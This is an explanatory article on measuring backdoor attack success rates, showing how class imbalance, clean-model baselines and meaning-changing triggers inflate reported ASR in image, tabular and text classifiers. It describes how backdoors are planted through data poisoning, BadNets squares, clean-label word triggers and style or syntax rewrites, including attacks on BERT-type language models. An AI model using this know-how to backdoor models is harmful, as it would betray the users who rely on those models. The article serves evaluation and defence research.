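# Baseline correction for backdoor attack success rates on imbalanced datasets

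## How is the success of a backdoor attack measured?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model's training so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer chosen by the attacker (the target label) whenever an input carries a particular mark (the trigger). Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. ASR is fairly easy to interpret when all the classes in a dataset are about the same size, but when one class dominates, it depends heavily on which inputs the researcher counts and how often the model gives the target label without the trigger.

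### Planting a backdoor

In the simplest case, an attacker takes some of the training images, paints a 3×3 block of pixels in the bottom right corner white, and changes the labels of those images to "aeroplane". A model trained on this data learns what dogs, ships and aeroplanes look like, but also learns that a white square in the corner means aeroplane. It labels a photograph of a dog "dog", but changes its answer to "aeroplane" if the square is added. This attack is called BadNets. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran it in this form in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, always with class 0 as the target, which is the aeroplane class in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A trigger can also be far less visible than a white square. For language models, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list single tokens, long text templates and even whole topics as triggers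 in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker alters. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write it as $\epsilon = M/N$, for $M$ altered examples out of $N$. Wu and colleagues tested rates from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. Some papers use a different denominator. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, insert triggers into 10% of the examples *outside* the target class. If the target class held 76% of the data, that would be 2.4% of the training set, so two attacks reported at 10% may differ about fourfold in the share of the training set they alter.

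BadNets is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker changes labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves every label unchanged and adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class. The model still learns to associate the trigger with that class, and a person who rechecks the labels finds nothing wrong. In *BITE*, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) did this to text classifiers by altering 1% of the training sentences. They worked ordinary words such as "just" and "really" into sentences of the target class until those words predicted the target label.

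Attacks also differ in which classes they redirect and to which labels. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) calls the types All2One, One2One and All2All. In an All2One attack, the trigger sends inputs of every class to a single target label. A One2One attack works only on one source class, for instance making the model label triggered trucks as deer without affecting triggered ships. An All2All attack gives each class its own wrong label, such as the next one in the list. The success rate of a One2One attack should therefore include only triggered inputs of the source class.

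### Clean accuracy and the raw rate

Evaluations report two numbers side by side. Let $f$ be the poisoned model, $T$ the function that adds the trigger, $t$ the target label and $D$ the test set, made up of inputs $x$ with true labels $y$. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly:

$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

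The raw attack success rate (raw ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label:

$$\text{Raw ASR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x))=t]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the set of test inputs to which the evaluator adds the trigger. An attacker wants a high ASR and high clean accuracy, since a fall in clean accuracy might alert the model's owner. A defender wants high clean accuracy and a low ASR. Papers use different names for success rates of this kind. Chapagain and colleagues report a "label flip rate", and *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports a "poison test accuracy".

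Clean accuracy can stay high even when a model fails on a small class, because large classes account for most of the score. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a label-flipping attack on a vehicle classifier whose training data contained about 3% trucks. After the attacker flipped 48 training labels, the model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, but overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Misclassifying every example of a class that makes up a share $\beta$ of the data lowers accuracy by at most $\beta$, so attacks on rarer classes are harder to detect from overall accuracy.

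### Which inputs count?

The formula for raw ASR leaves the set $S$ open, and papers fill it in different ways.

Popovic and colleagues use the all-inputs rate, which counts every triggered test input, including those that already belong to the target class. They do this to keep the denominator the same whichever class the attacker targets. They add that leaving out the target class makes little difference, especially when the ASR is close to 100%. Many papers are less explicit about whether they include the target class. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines ASR as the fraction of triggered test inputs classified as the target label, which fits the all-inputs rate but doesn't rule out that target-class inputs were excluded.

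Other papers exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, because labelling an aeroplane "aeroplane" is correct and doesn't show that the attack worked. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) defines ASR over non-target inputs only, as do Chapagain and colleagues. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) writes the same rate as a conditional probability, $P(f(T(x))=t \mid y\neq t)$.

A stricter rule also removes the non-target inputs that the model gets wrong without the trigger. If the model already mistakes a certain ship for an aeroplane, the white square did not cause that mistake. The resulting figure may be called the correct-only rate. The rule is familiar from research on adversarial examples, where an attacker alters inputs to fool a model without tampering with its training. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) adopts it to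 separate the attack's effect from ordinary classification errors, and *SoundBreak* (2026) does so to keep those errors from inflating the ASR. The drawback is that each model ends up with its own test set. In *MissClick* (2026), a study of attacks on models that click on screen elements, the same pool of 896 tasks shrank to 769 for one model and 801 for another.

Among backdoor papers, *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto et al., 2026) comes close to this rule. It defines ASR as the fraction of triggered malware samples that a clean model detects but the backdoored model classifies as benign. This definition uses a separate clean model to check correctness, but does not specify whether malware that the clean model misses stays in the denominator.

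The following example shows how much these rates can differ. Suppose a filter labels messages "harmless" or "abusive", and an attacker wants abusive messages to pass, so the target label is "harmless". The test set has six harmless messages and four abusive ones.

| Messages | Number | Answer without trigger | Answer with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 6 | harmless | harmless |
| Abusive | 1 | harmless | harmless |
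| Abusive | 1 | abusive | harmless |
| Abusive | 2 | abusive | abusive |

With the trigger in place, eight of the ten messages receive the target label, an all-inputs rate of 80%. Of the four abusive messages two do, so the non-target rate is 50%. The filter had caught three abusive messages before the trigger went in and now lets one of them through, which makes the correct-only rate 33%. All three figures describe the same model and the same trigger, and the trigger changed exactly one answer. (If a clean model catches the same three abusive messages, Utomo and colleagues' wording allows either one in three or one in four.)

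How does this square with Popovic and colleagues' remark that the difference is small? Write $\pi$ for the target class's share of the test inputs, and assume that triggered inputs of that class keep their correct label. Then

$$\text{all-inputs rate} = \pi + (1-\pi)\times\text{non-target rate}$$

and the gap between the two is $\pi(1-\text{non-target rate})$. With ten equal classes and a non-target rate of 95%, the gap is half a percentage point, and the remark holds. In the message filter, with $\pi = 0.6$ and a non-target rate of 50%, it is 30 points. The field has mostly worked under the kinder conditions. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has classes of exactly equal size and MNIST very nearly so.

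### Class imbalance and the constant classifier

A dataset is imbalanced when its classes differ markedly in size. Imbalance is usually summarized by the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Researchers who deliberately build imbalanced datasets tend to use either long-tailed or step imbalance. In long-tailed imbalance, class sizes decrease gradually, often by a constant factor from each class to the next. In step imbalance, some classes keep their full size and all the others are cut to the same small size.

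The ratio between the largest and smallest class sizes does not determine what share of the data belongs to the majority class, the most frequent one. For example, a dataset with ten classes, the largest with 5,000 examples and the smallest with 50, has a ratio of 100. If the class sizes shrink by a constant factor, the majority class holds about 40% of the data. If five classes have 5,000 examples and five have 50, each large class holds about 20%. If one class has 5,000 and the other nine have 50 each, the largest holds 92%. The class shares may also differ between the training and test sets, since experimenters who remove examples to make a training set imbalanced often leave the test set balanced.

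The majority share matters because it equals the accuracy of the constant classifier, a model that always predicts the majority class. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025), a study of backdoors in tabular data, reports class shares for five datasets and the accuracy of clean models on them. The imbalance ratios below follow from those shares.

| Dataset | Classes | Imbalance ratio | Accuracy of the constant classifier | Accuracy of clean models |
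|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 2 | 499 | 99.8% | 99.87–99.95% |
| Census income | 2 | 3.2 | 76% | 85.0–86.4% |
| Bank marketing | 2 | 1.1 | 53% | 81.8–87.0% |
| Higgs boson | 2 | 1.1 | 53% | 76.2–79.9% |
| Forest cover | 7 | 82 | 49% | 94.5–96.9% |

On the credit card data, a constant classifier that approves every transaction is 99.8% accurate but catches no fraud. The least accurate clean model beats it by less than 0.1 percentage points. A constant classifier is much less accurate on forest cover than on census income, even though forest cover has a far higher imbalance ratio, because the largest of forest cover's seven classes holds only about half the data.

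If the constant classifier is scored as if it contained a backdoor, with the majority class as the target label, its all-inputs and non-target rates are both 100%. Its correct-only rate is undefined because the model gets no non-target input right, so the denominator is zero. On the credit card data, this unpoisoned model would therefore show 99.8% clean accuracy and a 100% success rate, as a nearly perfect backdoor would.

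The target label and the majority class can easily be the same. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned examples in imbalanced data, assumes an attacker who deliberately relabels minority examples as the majority class. The overlap can also happen by accident when the target is chosen by convention. Gupta and colleagues use the first label of each dataset, which may be the most common label in an imbalanced dataset. Some papers try several targets. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a mean ASR of 93.04% across all ten CIFAR-10 classes as targets, so its result does not depend on one choice of label.

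Tajalli and colleagues also vary the target class. On credit card data with a 1% poisoning rate, one of their models reached an ASR of 99.86% with the majority class as the target and 99.99% with the fraud class. Fraud makes up 0.2% of the data, so a model that labels nearly every triggered input as fraud must be responding to the trigger. The majority-class figure is harder to interpret because the paper's formula averages over "poisoned inputs" without excluding any class. An ASR of 99.86% would be strong evidence of a backdoor if all of those inputs were frauds, but if they have the same class mix as the dataset, a competent clean model would give about 99.8% of them the target label anyway.

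Counting only non-target inputs lowers the ASR of an unpoisoned model, but not to zero, even when the classes are balanced. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* measures One2One attacks on 1,000 test images of the source class. A model trained on entirely clean labels still classified 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered truck images as deer. A raw ASR of 7% would therefore be almost all ordinary confusion for dogs and cats, but almost all due to the attack for trucks and deer. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) counts only non-target inputs in its classification tasks, so that the ASR reflects the trigger and not the base rate of the target output. It also reports the ASR of an unpoisoned model and excludes from its ranking any attack whose mean ASR does not exceed that figure by more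 than one standard deviation.

*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) computes a related measure from the poisoned model, applying the ASR formula to clean inputs and calling the result the false trigger rate. For the message filter, that rate is 70%, because the model labeled seven of the ten messages "harmless" before anyone added a trigger. Readers need to know how often the target label would have appeared anyway to interpret ASR as a measure of the attack, since an ASR of 80% is only 10 percentage points above a baseline of 70% but 80 points above a baseline of zero.

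## Why can a model with no backdoor score a high attack success rate?

A clean model, trained in the same way on the same data but without poisoning, can give the target label to a triggered input for four reasons. The input may already belong to the target class, so the label is correct. The model may mistake other classes for the target class because the target class is so common in the training data. The trigger may distort the input enough to cause an error. Or the trigger may change what the input shows or means, so that the target label becomes correct. All four can also raise the raw ASR of a poisoned model.

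### Inputs that already belong to the target class

The earlier formula for the all-inputs rate assumed that triggered inputs of the target class always keep their correct label. Suppose instead that only a share $r$ of them do. With $\pi$ again for the target class's share of the test inputs, and $A_{\text{nt}}$ for the non-target rate, the all-inputs rate becomes

$$A_{\text{all}} = \pi r + (1-\pi)A_{\text{nt}}$$

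The share $r$ can fall below 1 because the trigger makes the model misclassify target-class inputs, or because the target class is rare and the model often misclassifies it even without the trigger. The all-inputs rate minus the non-target rate is $\pi(r - A_{\text{nt}})$, so the all-inputs rate is higher whenever $r$ exceeds $A_{\text{nt}}$.

Suppose that 90% of the test inputs belong to the target class and the trigger has no effect. A perfect clean model has $r = 1$ and $A_{\text{nt}} = 0$, so it scores 90% on all inputs and 0% on non-target inputs. The constant classifier, as before, scores 100% on both. Excluding target-class inputs therefore removes the perfect model's entire baseline but doesn't reduce the constant classifier's. The non-target rates in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021), for example, still include all ordinary misclassifications as the target label.

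A clean model's accuracy limits how often it can give non-target inputs the target label without a trigger. Let $e$ be the model's error rate on untriggered inputs and $\pi$ the target class's share of those inputs. The rate is highest when every error is a non-target input that receives the target label, so it can be at most $e/(1-\pi)$. For a model with 94% accuracy on ten equal classes, the limit is 6.7%. On the credit card data that Tajalli and colleagues used, the least accurate clean model was right 99.87% of the time, but only 0.2% of the transactions were frauds. If the test set had the same class shares, the model could have approved up to 65% of the frauds. Their least accurate clean model on forest cover had an accuracy more than five points lower, but its limit is 11%.

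### The pull of the frequent class

The ceiling only shows what is possible. To see why a well-trained model would assign many minority inputs to the majority class, suppose the message filter reduces each message to a single hostility score $x$. Scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 for harmless messages and mean 2 for abusive ones. The attacker's target label is again "harmless".

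Let $\eta$ be the number of harmless messages for each abusive one. The most accurate classifier possible, known as the Bayes classifier, picks whichever label is more probable given the score. It therefore answers "harmless" when

$$\eta\, e^{-x^2/2} \ge e^{-(x-2)^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and cancelling the $x^2$ terms leaves a simple threshold:

$$x \le 1 + \frac{\ln \eta}{2}$$

When the classes are the same size, $\ln\eta = 0$ and the threshold is 1, halfway between the two means. At 9:1 the threshold is $1 + 2.197/2 = 2.10$, and at 99:1 it is 3.30. An abusive message gets through when its score falls below the threshold, which happens with probability $\Phi(\text{threshold} - 2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

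| Harmless : abusive | Threshold | Abusive messages let through | Harmless messages blocked | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 9:1 | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 93% |
| 99:1 | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 99% |

At 9:1 the threshold has moved past 2, the centre of the abusive class. An abusive message is about 7.4 times as likely as a harmless one to score exactly 2, but there are nine times as many harmless messages, so a message with that score is still more likely to be harmless (55%). Letting such messages through gives the highest overall accuracy, so a well-trained filter does it.

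An attacker could add a trigger that does nothing and report an ASR of 54% on non-target inputs. The ASR on all inputs would be 94%, since $0.9 \times 0.982 + 0.1 \times 0.539 = 0.938$.

Clean accuracy rises from 84% to 99% as the filter gets worse at catching abuse, so it can't be used to detect the problem. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) describes the same pattern for Bayes classifiers on normally distributed classes, where total error is highest when the classes are equal in size and falls as either one becomes dominant.

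The effect depends heavily on how far apart the classes are. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, derive the minority error for two normal classes whose means are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. Leaving out a factor that they add for the amount of training data per input dimension, it is

$$\text{minority error} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\ln \eta}{\Delta}\right)$$

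The first term reflects how much the classes overlap, and the second reflects the effect of class frequency. Since the second term is divided by $\Delta$, the same imbalance has less effect when the classes are far apart. The minority error exceeds 50% once $\eta$ exceeds $e^{\Delta^2/2}$, which is 7.4 for $\Delta = 2$ but nearly 3,000 for $\Delta = 4$.

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué also tested real classifiers. They took a balanced two-class genomic dataset and removed examples of one class to create ratios of 2:1, 3:1, and so on up to 100:1. For logistic regression and three other models with a fixed mathematical form, minority recall (the share of minority examples that the model labels correctly) fell from 75–80% with equal classes to nearly zero at 20:1. When the majority class is the target, the share of untriggered minority examples that a clean model labels as the target is one minus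 the minority recall. That share therefore rose from 20–25% to almost 100%.

Class frequency alone would account for most of that collapse. Under the Bayes classifier, two normally distributed classes with a 23% error rate when balanced would have a minority error of about 89% at 20:1. Scarcity of minority examples probably accounts for some of the rest, because the Bayes classifier uses the exact distributions, while a real model has to learn them from examples. At 100:1, a training set of 400 examples contains only about four from the minority class. With that little data, logistic regression labelled every test example as the majority class, while a random forest still recognized a few minority examples.

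Neural networks that classify images or text also tend to favour frequent classes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability that such a network estimates for a class as proportional to both how well the input fits the class and how frequent the class is. *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective* (2021) compares methods on long-tailed versions of the CIFAR image sets and finds that most earlier methods still tend to label rare-class images as majority ones. With many classes, however, these mistakes can be spread over several frequent labels, and only those that match the attacker's label count towards the baseline. The largest class is likely to receive the most of these mistakes, and *RPP* assumes that the attacker relabels minority examples as that class.

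The baseline also depends on whether the developer corrected for imbalance, so two clean models trained on the same data can have very different baselines. *CDMAD* (Lee and Kim, 2024) describes a standard correction called logit adjustment, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from the model's score for that class. In the message filter, this moves the threshold from 2.10 back to 1. The share of abusive messages that get through falls from 54% to 16%, but overall accuracy also falls, from 93% to 84%.

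Balancing the test set instead of the training data lowers the all-inputs baseline but not the non-target baseline. The model's bias toward the majority class comes from the class shares in the training data, whereas $\pi$ in the formula for the all-inputs rate comes from the test data. If the filter learns from messages at 9:1 and the evaluator tests it on equal numbers of each class, the all-inputs baseline drops from 94% to 76%. The non-target baseline remains 54% because the filter still lets through the same share of abusive messages.

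### What the trigger does to a clean model

A real trigger changes the input, and a clean model may respond to that change. Suppose the trigger in the message example blurs the evidence by moving every score halfway towards 1, the value that favours neither label. A filter trained on equal classes has its threshold at 1, so its decisions don't change and it still lets through 16% of the abusive messages. A filter trained at 9:1 has its threshold at 2.10, and the trigger raises the share of abusive messages below that threshold from 54% to 88%. If the trigger wiped out the evidence, every score would be 1 and this second filter would label every message harmless. The class shares in the training data alone can therefore determine how much a trigger damages a clean model.

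In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on inputs that differed increasingly from the training data, such as noisy photographs or sketches. They measured the difference by how easily a small separate model could tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions came to a constant. For classifiers, that constant is the share of each label in the training set, which is the best prediction a model can make without information about the input.

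Kang and colleagues trace this to how signals travel through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and adds constants called biases. Features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well with the weights than features of familiar inputs do, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues computed the output that the biases alone would produce, and it closely matched the label shares.

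On a balanced dataset with ten classes, the constant is 10% for each class and favours no label. If one class makes up 90% of the training data, the constant gives that class a probability of 90%. A prediction then needs to drift only part of the way to the constant before the frequent class becomes the model's answer. The link between label shares and ASR is an inference, as Kang and colleagues did not test backdoor triggers. They also found that adversarial examples can break the pattern, so a trigger optimized to fool the model might too. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that networks with unbounded outputs can drift towards extreme values instead, but this doesn't affect ordinary classifiers, whose outputs are probabilities.

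Lee and Kim showed a blank white image to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Those trained on balanced data gave all ten classes nearly equal probabilities, while those trained at an imbalance ratio of 100 gave very unequal ones. A white image contains nothing to recognize, so Lee and Kim treat the inequality as a measure of the classifier's bias towards each class. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (2024) reports that when classifiers trained on imbalanced data predicted the majority class, they relied on the corners of the image or on the bias in the final layer. These classifiers seem to predict the majority class unless they find evidence for the other one.

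Liu and colleagues took models trained on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 and tested them on images that belonged to none of the ten classes. When the models failed to reject an image as unfamiliar, they tended to assign it to a frequent class.

Blank images and pictures of unknown objects are extreme cases. A triggered image usually still shows an object from a known class, so a test with milder disturbances is more relevant. In *Orthogonal Uncertainty Representation of Data Manifold for Robust Long-Tailed Learning*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 200. It classified the training images of both frequent and rare classes accurately. When they gradually shifted the network's internal features of those images away from their original values, accuracy fell earlier and faster on the rare classes. This shows that rare classes are more fragile.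 Ma and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the network gave, so the result doesn't establish that the misclassified images were labeled as the largest class.

How much a trigger disturbs a clean model depends on its size. The white square of BadNets covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Text triggers can alter much more, because some attacks rewrite the whole sentence in a particular style or grammatical form. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) rewrote sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, in the style of poetry. They used a language model to estimate how improbable each rewritten sentence was, and flagged 21.1% as unlike the training data. They conclude that a clean model can reasonably misclassify such sentences, but do not report whether the flagged sentences were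 the ones it misclassified.

### Triggers that change the correct label

A trigger that rewrites a sentence can also change its meaning. Suppose the target class is "positive" and the trigger turns a negative review into a positive one. A model that answers "positive" has classified the rewritten review correctly, but its answer still counts as a successful attack in the ASR. Excluding target-class inputs doesn't prevent this, because evaluators normally filter by the original label, which here is negative.

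Shen and colleagues found cases like this among the restyled reviews. They used a method for detecting mislabelled data to flag suspicious sentences, then read them. One sentence called the film "the great work of polanski" but was counted as a negative review with a trigger. They give examples but don't report what share of the reviews are like this.

Gupta and colleagues measured the share for three attacks by comparing people's labels for 60 triggered SST-2 sentences per attack with the labels of the originals. One attack rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible, another forces them into a rare grammatical structure, and the third is their own attack, BITE. The grammatical attack could badly distort a sentence's meaning. For example, it turned a complaint that John Leguizamo was no dramatic actor in one film into "If Mr. Leguizamo can be a dramatic actor, he can be a comedian."

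The table shows the share of changed labels next to the raw ASR that Gupta and colleagues report for poisoned models on the same dataset, counting only non-target inputs.

| Attack | Triggered sentences whose label changed | Raw ASR of the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bible style | 20% | 17.0% |
| Grammatical structure | 38% | 30.9% |
| BITE | 22% | 62.8% |

SST-2 has only two labels, so a negative sentence whose label changes becomes positive, which was the target label. For the first two attacks, these changes alone would be enough to produce the whole ASR, so a model with no backdoor that classified every sentence correctly would score about as high as the poisoned one. BITE's ASR is far above its share of changed labels, so most of it needs some other explanation. With 60 sentences per attack, the shares of changed labels have a margin of error of 10 to 12 percentage points. They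 may also be too high, since people are likely to disagree about the label of a garbled sentence even if its meaning hasn't been reversed.

If the trigger changes a share $c$ of the non-target inputs so that they really belong to the target class, a perfect clean model will have a non-target rate of $c$. If the model labels all of these correctly but also mistakenly gives the target label to a share $b$ of the others, the rate is $c + (1-c)b$. Gupta and colleagues' clean model has an error rate of roughly 0.09 on ordinary SST-2 sentences. With $b = 0.09$ and $c = 0.20$, the baseline is 27%.

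None of this depends on class imbalance. SST-2 is evenly split, with 912 negative sentences among the 1,821 in its test set, but Shen and colleagues found that clean models gave the target label to about 80% of the poetry-style sentences. The causes they identify would explain only about half of that figure, even if every sentence flagged as unusual received the target label and another 20% had really changed their meaning. Shen and colleagues also report about 80% for clean models on Bible-style sentences, where Gupta and colleagues' *poisoned* models reached only 17.0%. The two teams probably generated or selected their test sentences differently.

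### When does the baseline stay near zero?

Class frequency matters little when a model can easily tell the classes apart. If the two groups of messages were six standard deviations apart instead of two, the best filter would let through only 0.4% of the abusive messages at 9:1 and 1.3% at 99:1. A highly imbalanced dataset can therefore still have a negligible baseline, as long as the trigger leaves intact the evidence that the model uses to tell the classes apart.

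The baseline is also low when there are many classes of equal size, because the errors are divided among many wrong labels. With $K$ equal classes and an error rate of $e$, an untriggered clean model's non-target rate, averaged over all possible targets, is $e/(K-1)$. For ten classes and 94% accuracy, that is 0.7%. The rate can still be much higher for individual pairs of similar classes, as the confusion between dogs and cats showed. Mild disturbances also have little effect here. When Ma and colleagues shifted the features of a network trained on balanced CIFAR-10, its overall accuracy fell by only 1.04 percentage points.

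If the target is a rare class, the model's bias towards the common class lowers the ASR. Suppose the attacker of the 9:1 filter wants harmless messages to be blocked, so the target label is "abusive". The non-target baseline is then 1.8%, and at 99:1 it is 0.05%. The all-inputs baseline at 9:1 is 6%, because only a tenth of the messages are abusive and the filter detects fewer than half of those. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué also found that, as the imbalance grew, most of their trained models predicted the minority class less often but were right more often when they did. Class frequency therefore can't easily explain a high ASR towards a rare class, although a trigger that changes the true label could still produce one without a backdoor.

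Small triggers that don't change the meaning usually keep the baseline low. When Shen and colleagues inserted fixed trigger words into sentences, clean models gave the target label to fewer than 9% of them. Rewriting sentences in a rare grammatical structure had less predictable effects. A clean version of the language model BERT gave the target label to 25% of the rewritten sentences from SST-2, whose labels are evenly split, but to fewer than 4% of those from OLID, a dataset of offensive language whose labels *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* describes as unbalanced.

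## How large has the baseline been in published experiments?

Few papers report how often an unpoisoned model gives the target label to triggered inputs. Where papers report this baseline or publish enough numbers to estimate it, it ranges from below 1% to above 99%. Much of the evidence comes from text classifiers tested on rewritten sentences and from a fraud dataset in which nearly every transaction belongs to one class.

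### Clean models on triggered text

Shen and colleagues trained each text classifier twice, once on clean data and once on poisoned data, and compared how often the two models gave the target label to triggered test sentences. Some triggers rewrote the sentence in the style of poetry, Shakespeare, the Bible or song lyrics. Others forced it into a rare grammatical structure or inserted fixed words. They used BERT and two smaller variants, ALBERT and DistilBERT, for the style triggers, and BERT and an older LSTM network for the grammatical trigger. Their datasets were SST-2, OLID, a set of forum posts labelled for hate speech, and AG's News, which sorts news articles into four equally common topics.

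| Trigger | Dataset | Model | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Hate speech | all three | 88.1–90.8% | 89.6–94.0% |
| Style | SST-2 | all three | 79.3–85.3% | 90.4–97.8% |
| Style | AG's News | all three | 80.3–86.8% | 94.0–98.0% |
| Grammar | SST-2 | LSTM | 47.59% | 93.08% |
| Grammar | SST-2 | BERT | 25.46% | 98.18% |
| Grammar | AG's News | LSTM | 4.82% | 98.49% |
| Grammar | AG's News | BERT | 6.02% | 94.09% |
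| Grammar | OLID | LSTM | 5.34% | 98.38% |
| Grammar | OLID | BERT | 3.76% | 99.19% |
| Inserted words | SST-2 | BERT | 8.92% | 100% |
| Inserted words | OLID | BERT | 8.24% | 100% |

Inserted words seem to have almost no effect on a clean model. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the style attack, reports that a clean BERT misclassified 8.3% of ordinary SST-2 sentences. A baseline of 8.92% is about what that model would produce without a trigger.

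The grammatical trigger has a larger effect on SST-2, and its size depends on the model. About half of the LSTM's raw ASR would have appeared without a backdoor, compared with about a quarter of BERT's. Ordinary classification errors probably explain part of the difference. When Shen and colleagues tested defences on poisoned models, the LSTM classified about 76% of ordinary SST-2 sentences correctly and BERT about 90%.

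BERT's baseline of 25.46% also matters for interpreting other papers' results. Gupta and colleagues found a raw ASR of 30.9% with BERT, using the same kind of grammatical trigger on the same dataset. That is only about five percentage points above the clean model's rate. This comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different rewritten sentences, but the grammatical attack may have achieved very little in Gupta and colleagues' clean-label setting.

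OLID is unbalanced, unlike SST-2, yet its baselines are among the lowest in the table. Shen and colleagues don't name the target label they used for OLID. If it was the rarer label, the model's bias towards the common one would have kept the baseline low.

The style triggers produce by far the highest baselines. On the hate-speech data, poisoning BERT with the lyrics trigger raised the attack success rate only from 90.75% to 90.93%. Shen and colleagues concluded that the style attack could not count as a backdoor attack on this dataset and left it out of their tests of defences.

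Qi and colleagues provide some independent evidence for one of Shen and colleagues' explanations, that rewriting can change the correct label. In a separate experiment, they searched for restyled SST-2 sentences that a clean model misclassified. Annotators judged 200 of these and found that only 49.5% kept the original sentiment. The share of changed labels is probably lower among all restyled sentences, since these 200 were selected from those the model misclassified.

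The style figures are open to doubt, however, because all nine of Shen and colleagues' poisoned results for the Bible style match those of Qi and colleagues to two decimal places. Retraining nine models would be unlikely to reproduce every figure so exactly, so Shen and colleagues probably copied the numbers from the earlier paper. If so, the clean and poisoned models may have been tested on different rewritten sentences, which may explain part of the difference between their rates.

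### What did the hate-speech experiments measure?

The hate-speech data looks like the clearest case of a common target label in these experiments. Qi and colleagues name "Clean" (not hateful) as the target label and say they counted only test sentences with the other label. Their style attack reached a raw ASR of 90.67% with BERT, 94.02% with ALBERT and 90.22% with DistilBERT. They report the accuracy of unpoisoned models but leave those models' ASR blank.

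Neither Qi and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues report the share of sentences in each class. The dataset's creators labelled 1,196 sentences as hateful and 9,507 (about 89%) as not hateful. Gupta and colleagues later divided these 10,703 sentences into training, development and test sets. A test set of 1,999 sentences, the size that Qi and colleagues used, should contain roughly 220 hateful ones.

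Their published percentages don't fit that number. All 18 ASRs they report for this dataset, with and without a defence, correspond to whole numbers of sentences out of 1,790. For example, 90.67% is 1,623 sentences and 7.09% is 127. If the denominator is 1,790, the triggered sentences cannot all have been hateful, because the entire dataset contains only 1,196 hateful sentences. But 1,790 is 89.5% of the test set, very close to the expected share of non-hateful sentences.

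So Qi and colleagues probably added the trigger to non-hateful sentences. Either the real target label was "hateful", or it was "not hateful" and they counted sentences that already had that label. Their results with ONION, a defence that deletes words that make a sentence less natural, make the second possibility unlikely. ONION reduced the ASR of RIPPLES, an attack that inserts rare words such as "cf", from 99.66% to 7.09% on BERT. If the target had been "not hateful", a model that was still 91.7% accurate would have given that label to most of these sentences after the trigger words were gone. The target was most likely "hateful", the rare class.

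The possible baseline depends heavily on the direction of the attack. Qi and colleagues' clean BERT made 153 errors on the 1,999 test sentences, 209 of which were hateful. If every error was a non-hateful sentence labelled hateful, the untriggered baseline for an attack targeting the hateful label would be 153 out of 1,790, or 8.5%, which is the highest it could be. For an attack in the other direction, the baseline could be as high as 153 out of 209, or 73%.

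Gupta and colleagues also name "clean" as their target for this dataset and count only non-target inputs. If they did this, their ASR is calculated from about 220 hateful sentences. In that case, the two papers' results are for attacks in opposite directions, one towards the common label and the other towards the rare one, and aren't directly comparable.

The baselines of 88–91% that Shen and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with any of this. They say they kept the original settings. If they used the same sentences and the same target, their clean DistilBERT would have labelled 89% of non-hateful posts as hateful after a single rewrite in the style of the Bible. Those posts would make up about 80% of the whole test set.

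Qi and colleagues attacked a clean DistilBERT much harder. They tried up to 50 rewrites of each test sentence in five styles, including the Bible style, and counted the attack as successful if any rewrite was mislabeled. The attack succeeded on only 31% of the sentences, and on 51% against BERT. A single rewrite should not succeed more than twice as often as a search that includes rewrites of the same kind.

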